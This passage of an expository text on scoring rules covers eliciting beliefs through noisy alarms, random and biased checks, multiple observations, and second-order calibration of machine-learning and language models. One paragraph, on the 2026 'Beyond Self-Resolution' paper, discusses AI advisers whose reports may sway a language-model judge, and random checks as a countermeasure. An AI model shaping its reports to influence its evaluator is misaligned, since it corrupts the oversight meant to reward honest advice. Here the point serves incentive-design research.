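and the average over the alarm's errors is the score the forecaster would have received for the valve's true state. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give this correction for any pair of known error rates, adapting a method for training machine-learning models on mislabelled data. If the alarm sounds with probability $s$ in a failure and $f$ otherwise, $w$ is $(1-f)/(s-f)$ after an alarm and $-f/(s-f)$ after silence. The formula breaks down only when $s=f$, which means that the alarm has nothing to do with the valve. An alarm that sounds less often in failures than otherwise is fine.

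Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because readings from rain gauges and other instruments contain errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes Ferro's 2017 correction, which makes the score computed from the faulty reading equal, on average, the proper score for the true value.

Sometimes no correction for measurement error is necessary. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 4 mm of rain will fall with probability 0.55 and 10 mm with probability 0.45, and the gauge reads 1 mm too high or 1 mm too low with equal probability. The mean is 6.7 mm for both the rain and the reading, so squared error against the reading still elicits the mean rainfall. The median rainfall is 4 mm, but the median reading is 5 mm, so absolute error against the reading elicits 5 mm instead of the median rainfall. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) reports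 that, in general, replacing the outcome with an unbiased stand-in is exactly harmless only for scores that elicit the mean.

### Which facts have an unbiased estimate

In their first corollary, Azrieli and colleagues extend the valve calculation to any hidden fact $\theta$ and any bounded function $g$ of it. If there are numbers $w(y)$, one for each outcome, such that

$$g(\theta)=\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y\mid\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

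then the mean of $g(\theta)$ is elicitable. Averaging both sides over the forecaster's belief $p$ gives $\mathbb E_p[g(\theta)]=\sum_y w(y)\lambda_p(y)$. The implied outcome distribution therefore determines the mean, which by Theorem 1 makes it elicitable.

Their second corollary is that, with finitely many possible outcomes, the mean of $g(\theta)$ is elicitable only if such numbers exist. If no weighted sum of the outcome probabilities equals $g$, then by linear algebra some shift of probability between the states of $\theta$ changes the mean of $g$ but leaves the probability of every outcome unchanged. Each report then has the same expected score under any two beliefs that differ by this shift. With infinitely many outcomes, it is enough that, for any finite list of beliefs, the mean of some weighted sum comes as close as desired to the mean of $g$ under every belief in the list.

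The second corollary quickly shows why the regulator's trial on one patient can't elicit the company's uncertainty about $\theta$. The estimate $w$ has one value for success and one for failure, so its average is a straight line in $\theta$. No straight line equals $\theta^2$, so the mean of $\theta^2$ isn't elicitable, and neither is the variance of $\theta$.

Now suppose the valve can also leak, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.2 when the valve is working, 0.55 when it is leaking and 0.9 when it has burst. The average of $w$ is then 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three states, so the evaluator can elicit the mean damage on that scale. The evaluator can't elicit the probability of a leak, because a forecaster who is certain of a leak and one who thinks working and burst are equally likely both give the alarm a probability of 0.55.

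### The cost of disagreeing about the alarm

The estimate $w$ is unbiased only for forecasters who accept the error rates behind it. Suppose a forecaster gives failure a probability of 0.7 but thinks the alarm catches only 60% of failures, while agreeing that it sounds in 20% of other cases. It expects an alarm with probability $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.2=0.48$, and its expected value of $w$ is

$$0.48\times\tfrac87-0.52\times\tfrac27=0.4.$$

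Its best report is therefore 0.4. The evaluator can't distinguish this forecaster from one who accepts the official rates and believes the valve probably hasn't failed.

A small disagreement about the alarm's rates matters more when the alarm separates the two states poorly. If a forecaster's view of each rate is within 2 percentage points of the agreed one, its probability of an alarm differs by at most 0.02 from the one the agreed rates imply. The evaluator divides that error by $s-f$, so with this alarm the best report is within about 0.03 of the forecaster's belief. With an alarm that sounds in 55% of failures and 45% of other cases, the same disagreement can move the best report by 0.2.

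Agreement about the average error rates isn't always enough either. Liu and colleagues assume that, given the true state, the forecaster's private information is independent of the measurement's errors. Suppose instead that false alarms happen only in hot rooms, where the alarm sounds for 40% of working valves. Half of all working valves are in hot rooms, so the overall false-alarm rate is still 20%, and the alarm catches 90% of failures everywhere. A forecaster who thinks the valve has failed with probability 0.3 and knows that the room is hot expects an alarm with probability 0.55, and does best by reporting 0.5. With the same belief in a cool room, it does best by reporting 0.1.

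An evaluator can try to settle such disputes by testing the alarm on valves whose state is already known and publishing the results. Forecasters then have a reason to agree on the error rates, if they accept that the sealed valve and its alarm resemble the tested ones.

Some schemes, such as those in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), score a report against other forecasters' reports. The only difference is that another forecaster's report replaces the alarm as the scored outcome.

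### When one observation reveals the whole belief

With some agreed observation models, the evaluator can elicit everything the forecaster believes about the hidden fact from a single observation. Azrieli and colleagues' first example is a problem statisticians faced in the Second World War. An army numbers its tanks from 1 upwards, and nobody outside the army knows how many it has. The evaluator sees the number on one tank, chosen at random. If there are $N$ tanks, each number from 1 to $N$ has probability $1/N$.

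To elicit the probability that there are at most $m$ tanks, let $w$ be 1 if the observed number is $m$ or less, $-m$ if it is exactly $m+1$, and 0 if it is higher. When $N$ is at most $m$, the observed number is too, so $w$ is always 1. When $N$ is larger, the first $m$ numbers contribute $m/N$ to the average and the number $m+1$ contributes $-m/N$, so the average is 0. This works for every $m$, and a single score can elicit all these probabilities together.

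Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to there being one, two and three tanks. Its probabilities of seeing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are then about 0.517, 0.317 and 0.167. The evaluator can recover the probability of at most two tanks as $0.517+0.317-2\times0.167=0.5$.

Azrieli and colleagues next consider loan defaults, supposing everyone agrees that the number of defaults next year has a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate $\theta$. A forecaster who is certain that the rate is 2 assigns probability 0.14 to there being no defaults. One who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 4 has the same mean but assigns probability 0.51 to there being no defaults. In general, different beliefs about the rate imply different distributions of counts. To prove this, they show that when the count is $k$, $(1+it)^k$ is an unbiased estimate of $e^{it\theta}$ for every real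 number $t$. The means of $e^{it\theta}$ for all $t$ determine the distribution of $\theta$.

The elicited belief is reliable only if the forecaster and the evaluator agree on the Poisson model. A forecaster may be certain about the average number of defaults but think that one default can trigger others. Under suitable assumptions about how many defaults occur together, this forecaster would report exactly the same distribution of counts as one who thinks defaults are independent but is unsure of the rate. The evaluator would then mistake a belief in contagion for uncertainty about $\theta$.

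Suppose a drug's effect on blood pressure follows a Gaussian linear model, meaning it is a linear function of the patient's age and weight plus a normally distributed error. The evaluator will observe the age, weight and result of one random patient. If the possible ages and weights vary enough and the unknown quantities lie within known limits, one score elicits the forecaster's full joint belief about the coefficients and the size of the error.

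This is possible because the forecaster reports before it knows which patient the evaluator will draw, so it must get the distribution of results right for every combination of age and weight. For a given patient, this distribution is a mixture of normal distributions, which reveals the forecaster's belief about that patient's average result and the size of the error. Each patient's average result is a different combination of the coefficients, and the beliefs for all patients together determine the joint belief about the coefficients and the size of the error. This argument requires normal errors. If the forecasters agree on the linear relationship but not on the shape of the error, Azrieli and colleagues show only that one observation elicits the mean of each coefficient.

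### Measurements for learning and measurements for incentives

Statisticians usually rank measurements by David Blackwell's ordering, in which one measurement is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first reproduces the second. Anyone trying to learn the hidden fact does at least as well with the more informative measurement. Azrieli and colleagues compare this ordering with a ranking by what each measurement can elicit.

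The two rankings have almost the same formula. Write $\pi_A(a\mid\theta)$ and $\pi_B(b\mid\theta)$ for the probabilities of the readings $a$ and $b$ of two measurements, each with finitely many readings. In both rankings, A is at least as good as B if there is a table of numbers $M(a,b)$ such that

$$\pi_B(b\mid\theta)=\sum_a \pi_A(a\mid\theta)\,M(a,b)$$

for every reading $b$ and state $\theta$. Blackwell's ranking requires the entries of $M$ to be probabilities. For elicitation they can be any numbers, including negative ones, because they only have to turn one set of payments into another.

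Noise therefore often does no harm to incentives. Suppose a laboratory reports the true result of the regulator's trial with probability 0.9 and otherwise reports the result of a coin toss. A drug that works on a share $\theta$ of patients then yields a reported success with probability $0.05+0.9\theta$. The noisy report is less useful for estimating $\theta$, but it elicits the same mean as an accurate report, with $w=0.95/0.9$ for a success and $w=-0.05/0.9$ for a failure. If the laboratory instead reverses the true result with probability 0.5, as in the previous section, nothing is elicitable. Noise does no harm to incentives whenever its table of probabilities has an inverse.

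For a valve that has either failed or is working, every alarm with $s\neq f$ elicits the same information as opening the valve. The table compares several such alarms, including the one Ana described. The last column shows how much more the score varies than if the evaluator opened the valve, for a forecaster who believes 0.3. This ratio, calculated with Liu and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected score, is the same for every strictly proper score.

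| Measurement | $w$ after an alarm | $w$ after silence | Variance of the score, relative to opening the valve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the valve | 1 if failed | 0 if working | 1 |
| Ana's alarm (60% of failures, never otherwise) | 1.67 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Agreed alarm (90% and 20%) | 1.14 | −0.29 | 2.35 |
| Weak alarm (55% and 45%) | 5.5 | −4.5 | 119 |
| Useless alarm (50% and 50%) | None exists | None exists | Not applicable |

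Blackwell's ranking doesn't order Ana's alarm and the agreed one, because adding noise to either can't reproduce the other. An alarm proves failure in Ana's version, while silence is better evidence of a working valve in the agreed version. The two are equal for elicitation, and the practical difference is in the variance. To measure a forecaster's average score as precisely as by opening the valves, an evaluator needs about 119 times as many valves with the weak alarm.

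The payments also have to cover a wider range. A forecaster who would receive 1 for a failed valve and 0 for a working one must instead receive 1.14 if the agreed alarm sounds and −0.29 if it doesn't. With the weak alarm, these payments become 5.5 and −4.5. If payments can't be negative, the evaluator can add a constant, but this raises the average payment. If payments must stay within a fixed range, the evaluator has to shrink them. The strongest available incentive is then $s-f$ times as strong as it would be if the evaluator could observe the valve directly (one tenth as strong with the weak alarm).

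Limiting payments brings the two rankings closer together but doesn't always make them the same. Suppose there are three possible states. Measurement A reveals the state half of the time and is otherwise blank, while measurement B always rules out one of the two wrong states, chosen at random. Adding noise to A can't reproduce B, because a blank doesn't reveal which states are wrong. Azrieli and colleagues nevertheless show that for any payments between 0 and 1 based on B, there are payments in the same range based on A with the same expected value for every report and belief.

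Better measurements don't automatically allow harsher penalties for lying. If the regulator tests ten patients instead of one but still pays an honest company the same amount on average for each belief, the expected loss from any given misreport stays the same. This is because the loss in the tangent construction depends only on the curve of honest forecasters' expected payments, whatever data determine the payments.

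### Random checks

An evaluator who doesn't trust any alarm can open a few valves at random. Suppose it opens each valve with probability $e$, independently of everything else. It pays the score divided by $e$ if it opens the valve and nothing otherwise. The forecaster's expected payment is

$$e\times\frac{S(r,\theta)}{e}+(1-e)\times 0=S(r,\theta)$$

for each state $\theta$ of the valve, the same as if the evaluator opened every valve. Without the division, the honest report would still be best, but the incentive would be only $e$ times as strong.

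Random checks can therefore outweigh an outside stake that payments based on the alarm couldn't. Ben believes that the valve has failed with probability 0.1, and his firm earns one euro if he reports more than 0.4. Suppose he is paid $K\big(1-(r-y)^2\big)$, where $r$ is his report and $y$ is 1 for a failed valve and 0 for a working one. If the evaluator opens every valve, reporting more than 0.4 lowers his expected payment by at least $0.09K$, so a top payment $K$ of about 11.1 euros is enough to outweigh the firm's euro. If the evaluator opens 1% of the valves, $K$ rises to about 1,110 euros. An evaluator who can pay at most 100 euros per valve must open at least about 11% of them.

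The probability of a check may depend on the report, as long as it never falls to zero and the evaluator divides the score by it. This also solves the problem of the official who takes only one of two actions. In the earlier example, the true chances of success were 0.5 and 0.25, and the forecaster gained by falsely giving the first action a chance of 0.2. Suppose the official takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides the squared error by the probability of the action taken. Honest forecasts then have an expected score of −0.44, compared with −0.53 for the false one. The drawback is that the official takes the less promising action in one case out of ten.

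*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, characterises the decision procedures that give experts a reason to reveal their beliefs about every action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) applies the method to markets in which traders forecast the results of each action. If every action has some chance of being chosen, a trader's expected payoff is the same as it would be with a separate, strictly proper market for each action.

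Checks can also help when a report might sway the evaluator who judges it. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies systems that pay advisers, including AI agents, for written reports, which a language model may later judge. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that a report can shift the probability of any verdict about it, and let $L$ measure how much the payment varies with the verdict. The expected advantage of honest advice shrinks by at most $2L\varepsilon$. Raising all payments in proportion doesn't help, because $L$ grows as fast as the advantage. Settling a random share of cases by a reference that the adviser can't influence reduces $\varepsilon$ in proportion to that share.

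### Biased checks

Many checks aren't independent of the fact they reveal. Failed valves tend to come to light because something goes wrong, while nobody looks at the ones that work. Suppose the evaluator finds out about 50% of failures but confirms only 10% of working valves, and scores the forecaster on those cases alone. For a forecaster who believes 0.3, the best report is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.5}{0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.1}=0.68.$$

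This is the reweighting result from Gneiting's work on percentage error, with the chance of a check as the weight. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) applies it to the public habit of judging forecasters only after disasters. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, one forecaster reported the best possible prediction and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict and disappears when the forecasts are accurate enough.

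If everyone agrees on the chances of a check, the evaluator can correct the bias by dividing the score by 0.5 when it finds a failure and by 0.1 when it confirms a working valve. Both states then count as much as they would if the evaluator opened every valve, and the best report returns to 0.3. Like the alarm, this correction depends on agreement about the chances. A forecaster who puts the chance of failure at 0.3 but thinks that 80% of failures come to light, rather than 50%, does best by reporting 0.41.

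Division fails if one state can never be observed. When the evaluator finds half of all failures, with no false alarms, but can never confirm that a valve is working, scoring only the discovered failures makes 1 the best report for anyone who thinks failure is possible. The evaluator should instead score every valve and treat "nothing found" as a reading. Then $w$ is 2 for a discovered failure and 0 for every other valve, and the payment $2wr-r^2$ again elicits the probability of failure. The forecaster now loses $r^2$ on each valve where no failure is found, which discourages exaggeration.

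## Reports of how sure the forecaster is of its own probability

Two forecasters can report the same probability for different reasons. Suppose Dora has examined a coin and is certain that it is fair. Emil has another coin, which he knows has either two heads or two tails, and he thinks these are equally likely. Each gives their own coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads on the next toss. Dora's uncertainty comes from chance, so learning more about her coin wouldn't reduce it, but Emil's comes from ignorance, and he could remove it by looking at his coin. Machine-learning researchers call Dora's kind of uncertainty aleatoric and Emil's epistemic. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more research before acting on a forecast.

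### One toss or two

Let $\theta$ be the coin's probability of heads, and let $\mu$ be the mean of the forecaster's belief about $\theta$. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of one toss splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu)=\mathbb E[\theta(1-\theta)]+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The term $\mathbb E[\theta(1-\theta)]$ is the variance the forecaster attributes to chance, and $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ measures how unsure it is of $\theta$. The table also includes Faye, who thinks every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

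| | Dora | Emil | Faye |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance from chance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Variance from ignorance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Probability that two tosses match | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Probability of heads after seeing one head | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

One toss can't distinguish the three forecasters, because they all give heads the same probability. With two tosses, the evaluator can ask for the probability that they match and pay $1-(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the report and $y$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Dora maximizes her expected payment by reporting 0.5, Emil by reporting 1 and Faye by reporting 0.67. The match probability equals $1-2\,\mathbb E[\theta(1-\theta)]$, so together with the probability of heads it determines how much of the variance of a toss comes from ignorance of $\theta$.

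Both tosses must be of the same coin. If Emil thinks each coin in a box independently has two heads or two tails, he expects tosses of two different coins to match with probability 0.5, just as Dora does.

The evaluator needs two reported numbers to elicit $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, however many times it tosses the coin. Expected scores are still linear in the belief about $\theta$, so the level-set test applies. $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is 0 for a forecaster certain that the coin has two heads and for one certain that it has two tails, but it is 0.25 for Emil, whose belief is an even mixture of theirs. The test therefore rules out any score for a single reported number.

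A forecaster has little incentive to report slight uncertainty about $\theta$ when there are only two tosses. If its belief about $\theta$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, it expects a match with probability 0.505. Claiming to be certain that the coin is fair would worsen its expected score by only 0.000025. More tosses make the difference easier to see. In 100 tosses, this forecaster expects the number of heads to have a standard deviation of about 7, while Dora expects 5.

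### Trading reported numbers for observations

In *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) study scores that compare one report with several independent outcomes. They credit a 2015 paper with the idea of tossing a coin twice to elicit someone's confidence in an estimate of its bias. In their own setting, the forecaster has a definite distribution in mind and expects every outcome to be drawn from it.

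Their leading example is the variance, which no score can elicit from a single number and a single outcome. With two draws $y_1$ and $y_2$, the score is

$$S(r,y_1,y_2)=-\Big(r-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\Big)^2.$$

The best report is the mean of $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$. Expanding the square gives $\tfrac12\big(2\,\mathbb E[Y^2]-2\mu^2\big)$, the variance of the outcome, where $\mu$ is now the outcome's mean. The earlier forecaster believes the outcome is 0 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Two draws differ with probability 0.18, and half the squared difference is then 2, so the best report is 0.36, the true variance.

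If a forecaster is unsure of the distribution, the same score elicits only the variance that the forecaster attributes to chance. Emil, for example, gives a single toss a variance of 0.25, but his best report is 0 because he expects two tosses to agree.

The level-set test doesn't rule out the score, because the evaluator now scores pairs of outcomes. A coin that always lands tails has variance 0, and so does one that always lands heads. Mixing their distributions of pairs gives pairs that always match, which is what Emil expects, and the score assigns this mixture a value of 0 too. Two independent tosses of a fair coin have a different distribution, which isn't a mixture of those two. The straight-line argument applies only to the space of all distributions of pairs, and the distributions of independent pairs form a curve in that space.

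An extra observation can greatly reduce how many numbers a forecaster has to report. The 2-norm of a distribution, $\sqrt{\sum_y p(y)^2}$, measures how concentrated it is. With 1,000 possible outcomes and one observation, the forecaster has to report 999 numbers, which specify the whole distribution. With two observations, one number is enough, because $\sum_y p(y)^2$ is the probability that two independent draws are equal. The evaluator scores the forecaster's report of that probability and takes the square root of the report to get the 2-norm. Similarly, $k$ observations reduce the number of reports needed for the $k$-norm to one.

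Scoring a one-number report against two observations doesn't make every statistic elicitable. The fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, is a counterexample. For a coin with probability of heads $p$, it depends only on $x=p(1-p)$. It equals 0.07 when $x$ is 0.1 or 0.233, and 0.08 when $x$ is 0.133 or 0.2. Suppose we mix each of these coins evenly with the coin whose probability of heads is $1-p$, so that heads and tails are symmetric. We can then weight the two values of $x$ in each group so that two tosses of a coin drawn from either group differ with probability 0.3. Both groups then give the same distribution of pairs. A score that elicited the moment would have to make 0.07 the only best report for that distribution and also make 0.08 the only best report, which is impossible.

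Two draws also help with multiple-choice questions. To ask whether the variance is above a threshold $v$, the evaluator can give the answer "high" a score of $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2-v$ and the answer "low" a score of zero. With one draw, the boundaries between beliefs that call for different answers must be flat. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that with $m$ draws, nearly any boundary defined by a polynomial of degree $m$ is possible.

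Most data sets have only one outcome per case. *Multi-Observation Regression* (Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) fits scores that need several outcomes per case by treating nearby cases as repeated draws. Its "sliding window" method sorts the cases by an input such as temperature and groups neighbouring ones. A bank has only one loss per day, for example, but losses on adjacent days might serve as repeated draws. The method assumes that the distribution of outcomes changes gradually with the inputs. If two neighbouring cases have means that differ by $\delta$, half the squared difference between their outcomes overstates the variance by $\delta^2/2$ on average. The method suits problems with few inputs, because the data needed to find close neighbours grows very fast with the number of inputs. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

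In *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, Ramdas (2026) uses a second observation to elicit a mean under constraints on the rewards. A buyer wants a developer to report the average effect of a technology before an experiment tests it. Rewards can't be negative, and if the technology's mean falls short of a required threshold, the expected reward can't exceed the cost of the experiment. Each reward rule must also be admissible, meaning that no other valid rule pays at least as much in every case and more in some. For measurements that can't be negative, Ramdas proves that no set of such rules makes the true mean the only best report if the buyer sees one observation, but that some set does if the buyer sees two independent observations. With one observation, a developer whose mean exceeds the threshold always prefers the rule that bets most heavily on a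 high result. With two, the expected reward can also include the square of the mean, so developers with different means can prefer different rules. Without these constraints, squared error elicits the mean from a single observation.

### How many observations reveal a whole belief

Azrieli and colleagues show that if one observation elicits the mean of $g_1(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a hidden parameter, and another elicits the mean of $g_2(\theta)$, the two together elicit the mean of the product $g_1(\theta)\,g_2(\theta)$, provided that the observations are independent once $\theta$ is fixed. For a coin, each toss is an unbiased estimate of $\theta$, so the product of two tosses is an unbiased estimate of $\theta^2$. This is why $n$ tosses, like $n$ patients in the regulator's trial, elicit the means of $\theta,\theta^2,\dots,\theta^n$. By the same result, if $n$ observations elicit the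 mean of some quantity, $2n$ observations elicit the forecaster's variance for it.

Two observations are enough to tell whether the forecaster claims to know the parameter exactly, as long as different parameter values imply different outcome distributions. They let the evaluator elicit the forecaster's mean and variance for the true probability of every observable event. If all these variances are zero, the forecaster is certain of every probability and therefore of the parameter. The means then show which parameter value it believes is true, though it may be wrong.

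Eliciting a full belief takes more data. The regulator, for example, needed 100 patients when there were 101 possible shares. Under the same condition, $n-1$ observations are enough for a parameter with $n$ possible values. Suppose a coin has two tails, is fair or has two heads. A forecast for two tosses then reveals the forecaster's probability of each type. The probability that the tosses differ is half the probability that the coin is fair, and the probability of two heads then gives the probability of a two-headed coin.

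As with the regulator's patients, no finite number of tosses is enough if $\theta$ can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose Faye thinks all values of $\theta$ are equally likely, while Gil thinks $\theta$ is either 0.211 or 0.789 with equal probability. The means of $\theta$, $\theta^2$ and $\theta^3$ are the same for both, so they agree on the probability of every result of up to three tosses. But Faye gives four heads in four tosses a probability of 0.200, and Gil gives it 0.194.

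Only an infinite supply of tosses would reveal every belief, and it would also reveal the true value of $\theta$, so the evaluator would no longer need the forecaster. Azrieli and colleagues show that if the belief has a density that doesn't change too abruptly, the evaluator can use $n$ observations to elicit an approximation whose squared error, summed over all values of $\theta$, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ or faster. A single observation with infinitely many possible values can sometimes reveal the whole belief, as the tank numbers and loan defaults did.

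### Training a model to state its own ignorance

Machine-learning developers have tried to train models to state their ignorance using one outcome per case. Instead of a probability, the model outputs a distribution $Q$ over possible probabilities, and a narrow $Q$ is supposed to mean that the model knows the probability well. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined the losses that developers were using for this. One common choice is to average an ordinary loss over $Q$. For squared error and a coin, with $m$ for the mean of $Q$, this is

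$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(\theta-y)^2\big]=(m-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta).$$

Any spread in $Q$ adds to the loss whatever the outcome, so the model minimizes its loss by putting all of $Q$'s probability on one value of $\theta$. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, that value is 0.7. After a single toss that lands heads, it is 1, meaning that the coin is certain to land heads.

Developers counter this by adding a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty can make the model report too much uncertainty. If the loss is the Brier score and the model has learned that the coin is fair, its best output is a density proportional to $e^{-2(\theta-1/2)^2/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=1$, the density at $\theta=0$ is still 61% of the density at $\theta=0.5$, so the model does best by reporting a nearly flat distribution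 even though it has learned the coin's probability exactly.

Bengs and colleagues call a loss appropriate if the output that minimises it on a data set meets two conditions. First, the stated uncertainty must, on average, never rise as the data set grows, and must at some point fall. Second, with unlimited data, the output must converge to certainty about the true probability. They prove that averaging a convex loss, such as the Brier score or the logarithmic loss, is not appropriate, because the output that minimises the average is always certain. When a penalty with weight $\lambda$ is added, the loss fails the first condition if $\lambda$ is too small and the second if it is too large. Their bounds leave open whether some intermediate $\lambda$ could meet both.

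They also simulated coins with a 50% or a 5% chance of heads and found the best output for between 10 and 100,000 tosses. They measured its spread by entropy, which ranged from 0 for certainty to 9.97 for the uniform distribution. With $\lambda$ of 0 or 0.00001, the entropy was 0 at every sample size. For the fair coin, $\lambda=1$ gave an entropy of 9.6 after 10 tosses and 3.2 after 100,000, and $\lambda=10$ gave 10.0 and 4.9. They stress that the larger values leave the output well short of certainty. However, with $\lambda=10$ the entropy fell by about 1.66 for each tenfold increase beyond 1,000 tosses, as it would if the width of $Q$ shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, like ordinary statistical uncertainty. The simulation is better evidence that the developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines how uncertain the model appears.

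In the 2022 definition, ignorance depends on the amount of data, which isn't the same as a belief about a parameter. Dora was certain before the first toss because she had examined the coin, and her honest report has no spread at any sample size. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) moved to the question of whether a loss can elicit a belief the learner already holds. If the learner believes $Q$ and reports $\hat Q$, its expected loss is

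$$S_2(\hat Q,Q)=\mathbb E_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{Y\sim p}\big[L_2(\hat Q,Y)\big].$$

They call this a second-order score, and their theorem for classification shows that it can't be strictly proper for two kinds of loss:

- losses that are nearly continuous and fall exactly when the report gives the actual outcome a higher average probability
- losses that sometimes favour a report giving the actual outcome a lower average probability, as penalties for departing from the uniform distribution can, under a further condition on the other outcomes

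They prove a similar result for numerical outcomes, which covers a widely used loss called deep evidential regression. They conclude that there "seems to be" no strictly proper loss of this type. In fact none can exist, because the setting is the one-toss case of Theorem 1, with the true probability as the hidden fact. The expected loss depends on $Q$ only through the average probabilities $Q$ implies, so Dora and Emil expect the same loss from every report.

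Bengs and colleagues add that testing $Q$ directly would require a sample of true probabilities to compare it with, which cannot exist because each case has only one true probability. They infer that any statement of ignorance must depend on a prior.

### Predicting two answers at once

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, avoid the missing data by defining ignorance across cases. A model often can't tell some cases apart and gives all of them the same probability. If it gives heads a probability of 0.5 for a group of coins, all of them may be fair, or half may have two heads and half two tails. Either way the model is calibrated, because its probability matches the group's average. Johnson and colleagues call it second-order calibrated if it also correctly reports how the true probabilities vary and covary within the group. The variance is 0 if all the coins are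 fair and 0.25 if half have two heads and half two tails.

To train such a model, they collect two independent answers for each question, for example from two human labellers, and train it to predict the pair with cross-entropy. Write $\hat p(y)$ for the probability the model gives to an answer $y$, and $\hat p(y\mid y)$ for the probability it gives to $y$ when it already knows that the other answer was $y$. The model's estimate of its own ignorance is

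$$\hat V(y)=\hat p(y)\,\big(\hat p(y\mid y)-\hat p(y)\big).$$

The paper compares this to peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't know the material. For heads, the formula gives $0.5\times(0.5-0.5)=0$ for Dora, $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$ for Emil and 0.08 for Faye. These are the ignorance terms in the table of coins.

The central theorem is that a model calibrated at predicting pairs is second-order calibrated at predicting single answers, and that each second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated model of pairs. Developers can therefore use existing methods for calibrating ordinary predictions. The theorem also gives error bounds. For example, if a calibrated model reports $\hat V=0.0005$ for a group of coins to which it assigns a 0.5 probability of heads, at least 95% of those coins have a true probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

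A low ratio $\hat p(y)/\hat p(y\mid y)$ is a warning that the true process might never produce the answer $y$. For a calibrated model, one minus the average ratio is an upper bound on how often the model gives an answer that the process would never produce. Emil's ratio for "heads" is 0.5, and he does think there is a 50% chance that the coin can't land heads. Dora's ratio is 1.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in which more than 50 people labelled each picture with one of ten categories. The models had to predict what share of people chose each label. The table shows the squared error the model expected in its own probabilities, the actual squared error, and the calibration error, which measures the gap between the two across groups of predictions. In the harder version, the researchers scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra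 categories. SNGP is a network design meant to improve uncertainty estimates, and evidential deep learning is one of the methods that Bengs and colleagues criticised.

| Method | Expected / actual error | Calibration error | Expected / actual error, harder version | Calibration error, harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 / 0.148 | 0.134 |
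| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 / 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 / 0.418 | 0.387 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 / 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 / 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 / 0.150 | 0.011 |

The ensemble of eight networks estimates ignorance from how much its members disagree. Its estimate stayed the same on the harder task even though its actual error nearly tripled, because networks can agree and be wrong in the same way. Training on pairs did not reduce the accuracy of the SNGP network, which chose the correct category for 94.9% of the original pictures, the same as the ensemble.

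In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were true statements that varied in wording and content, so a low probability for an answer could mean either that the model didn't know the digit or that there were many correct things to say. They sampled 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false answers was usually at or below the bound. When answers were filtered by how close the ratio was to 1, the share of false answers that remained was similar to or lower than with standard filters, such as the total probability of the answer.

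The bound assumes that the model is calibrated on pairs, but this model was not perfectly calibrated. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were 10,000 or more, mostly when the sampled answer was malformed.

### Asking a language model how sure it is of a probability

Suppose a language model gives a probability of 70% and a user asks how sure it is of that number. For a settled fact, such as whether a particular digit of π is odd, the 70% already determines the answer. The true probability is either 0 or 1, so all of the model's uncertainty is ignorance, and the variance of its belief about the true probability is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ whatever else it reports.

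When the outcome varies, a forecaster's probability doesn't determine how sure it is of that probability. A model that gives a 70% probability that a randomly chosen radiologist would call a scan abnormal may believe that 70% of radiologists would do so, or it may believe that they all agree but be unsure which way. Developers who grade the model against one radiologist per scan give it no reason to report which it believes. With two radiologists per scan, they can score the model's probability that both call the scan abnormal, which is 0.49 if the model is certain of the 70% share and 0.70 if it thinks they all agree.

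The two answers must be independent given the scan. Suppose the second radiologist copies the first in half of cases. If a scan divides radiologists evenly and the model assigns probability 1 to that even split, its probability that the two agree would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. Its best report would then indicate an ignorance of 0.125, although its actual ignorance is zero.

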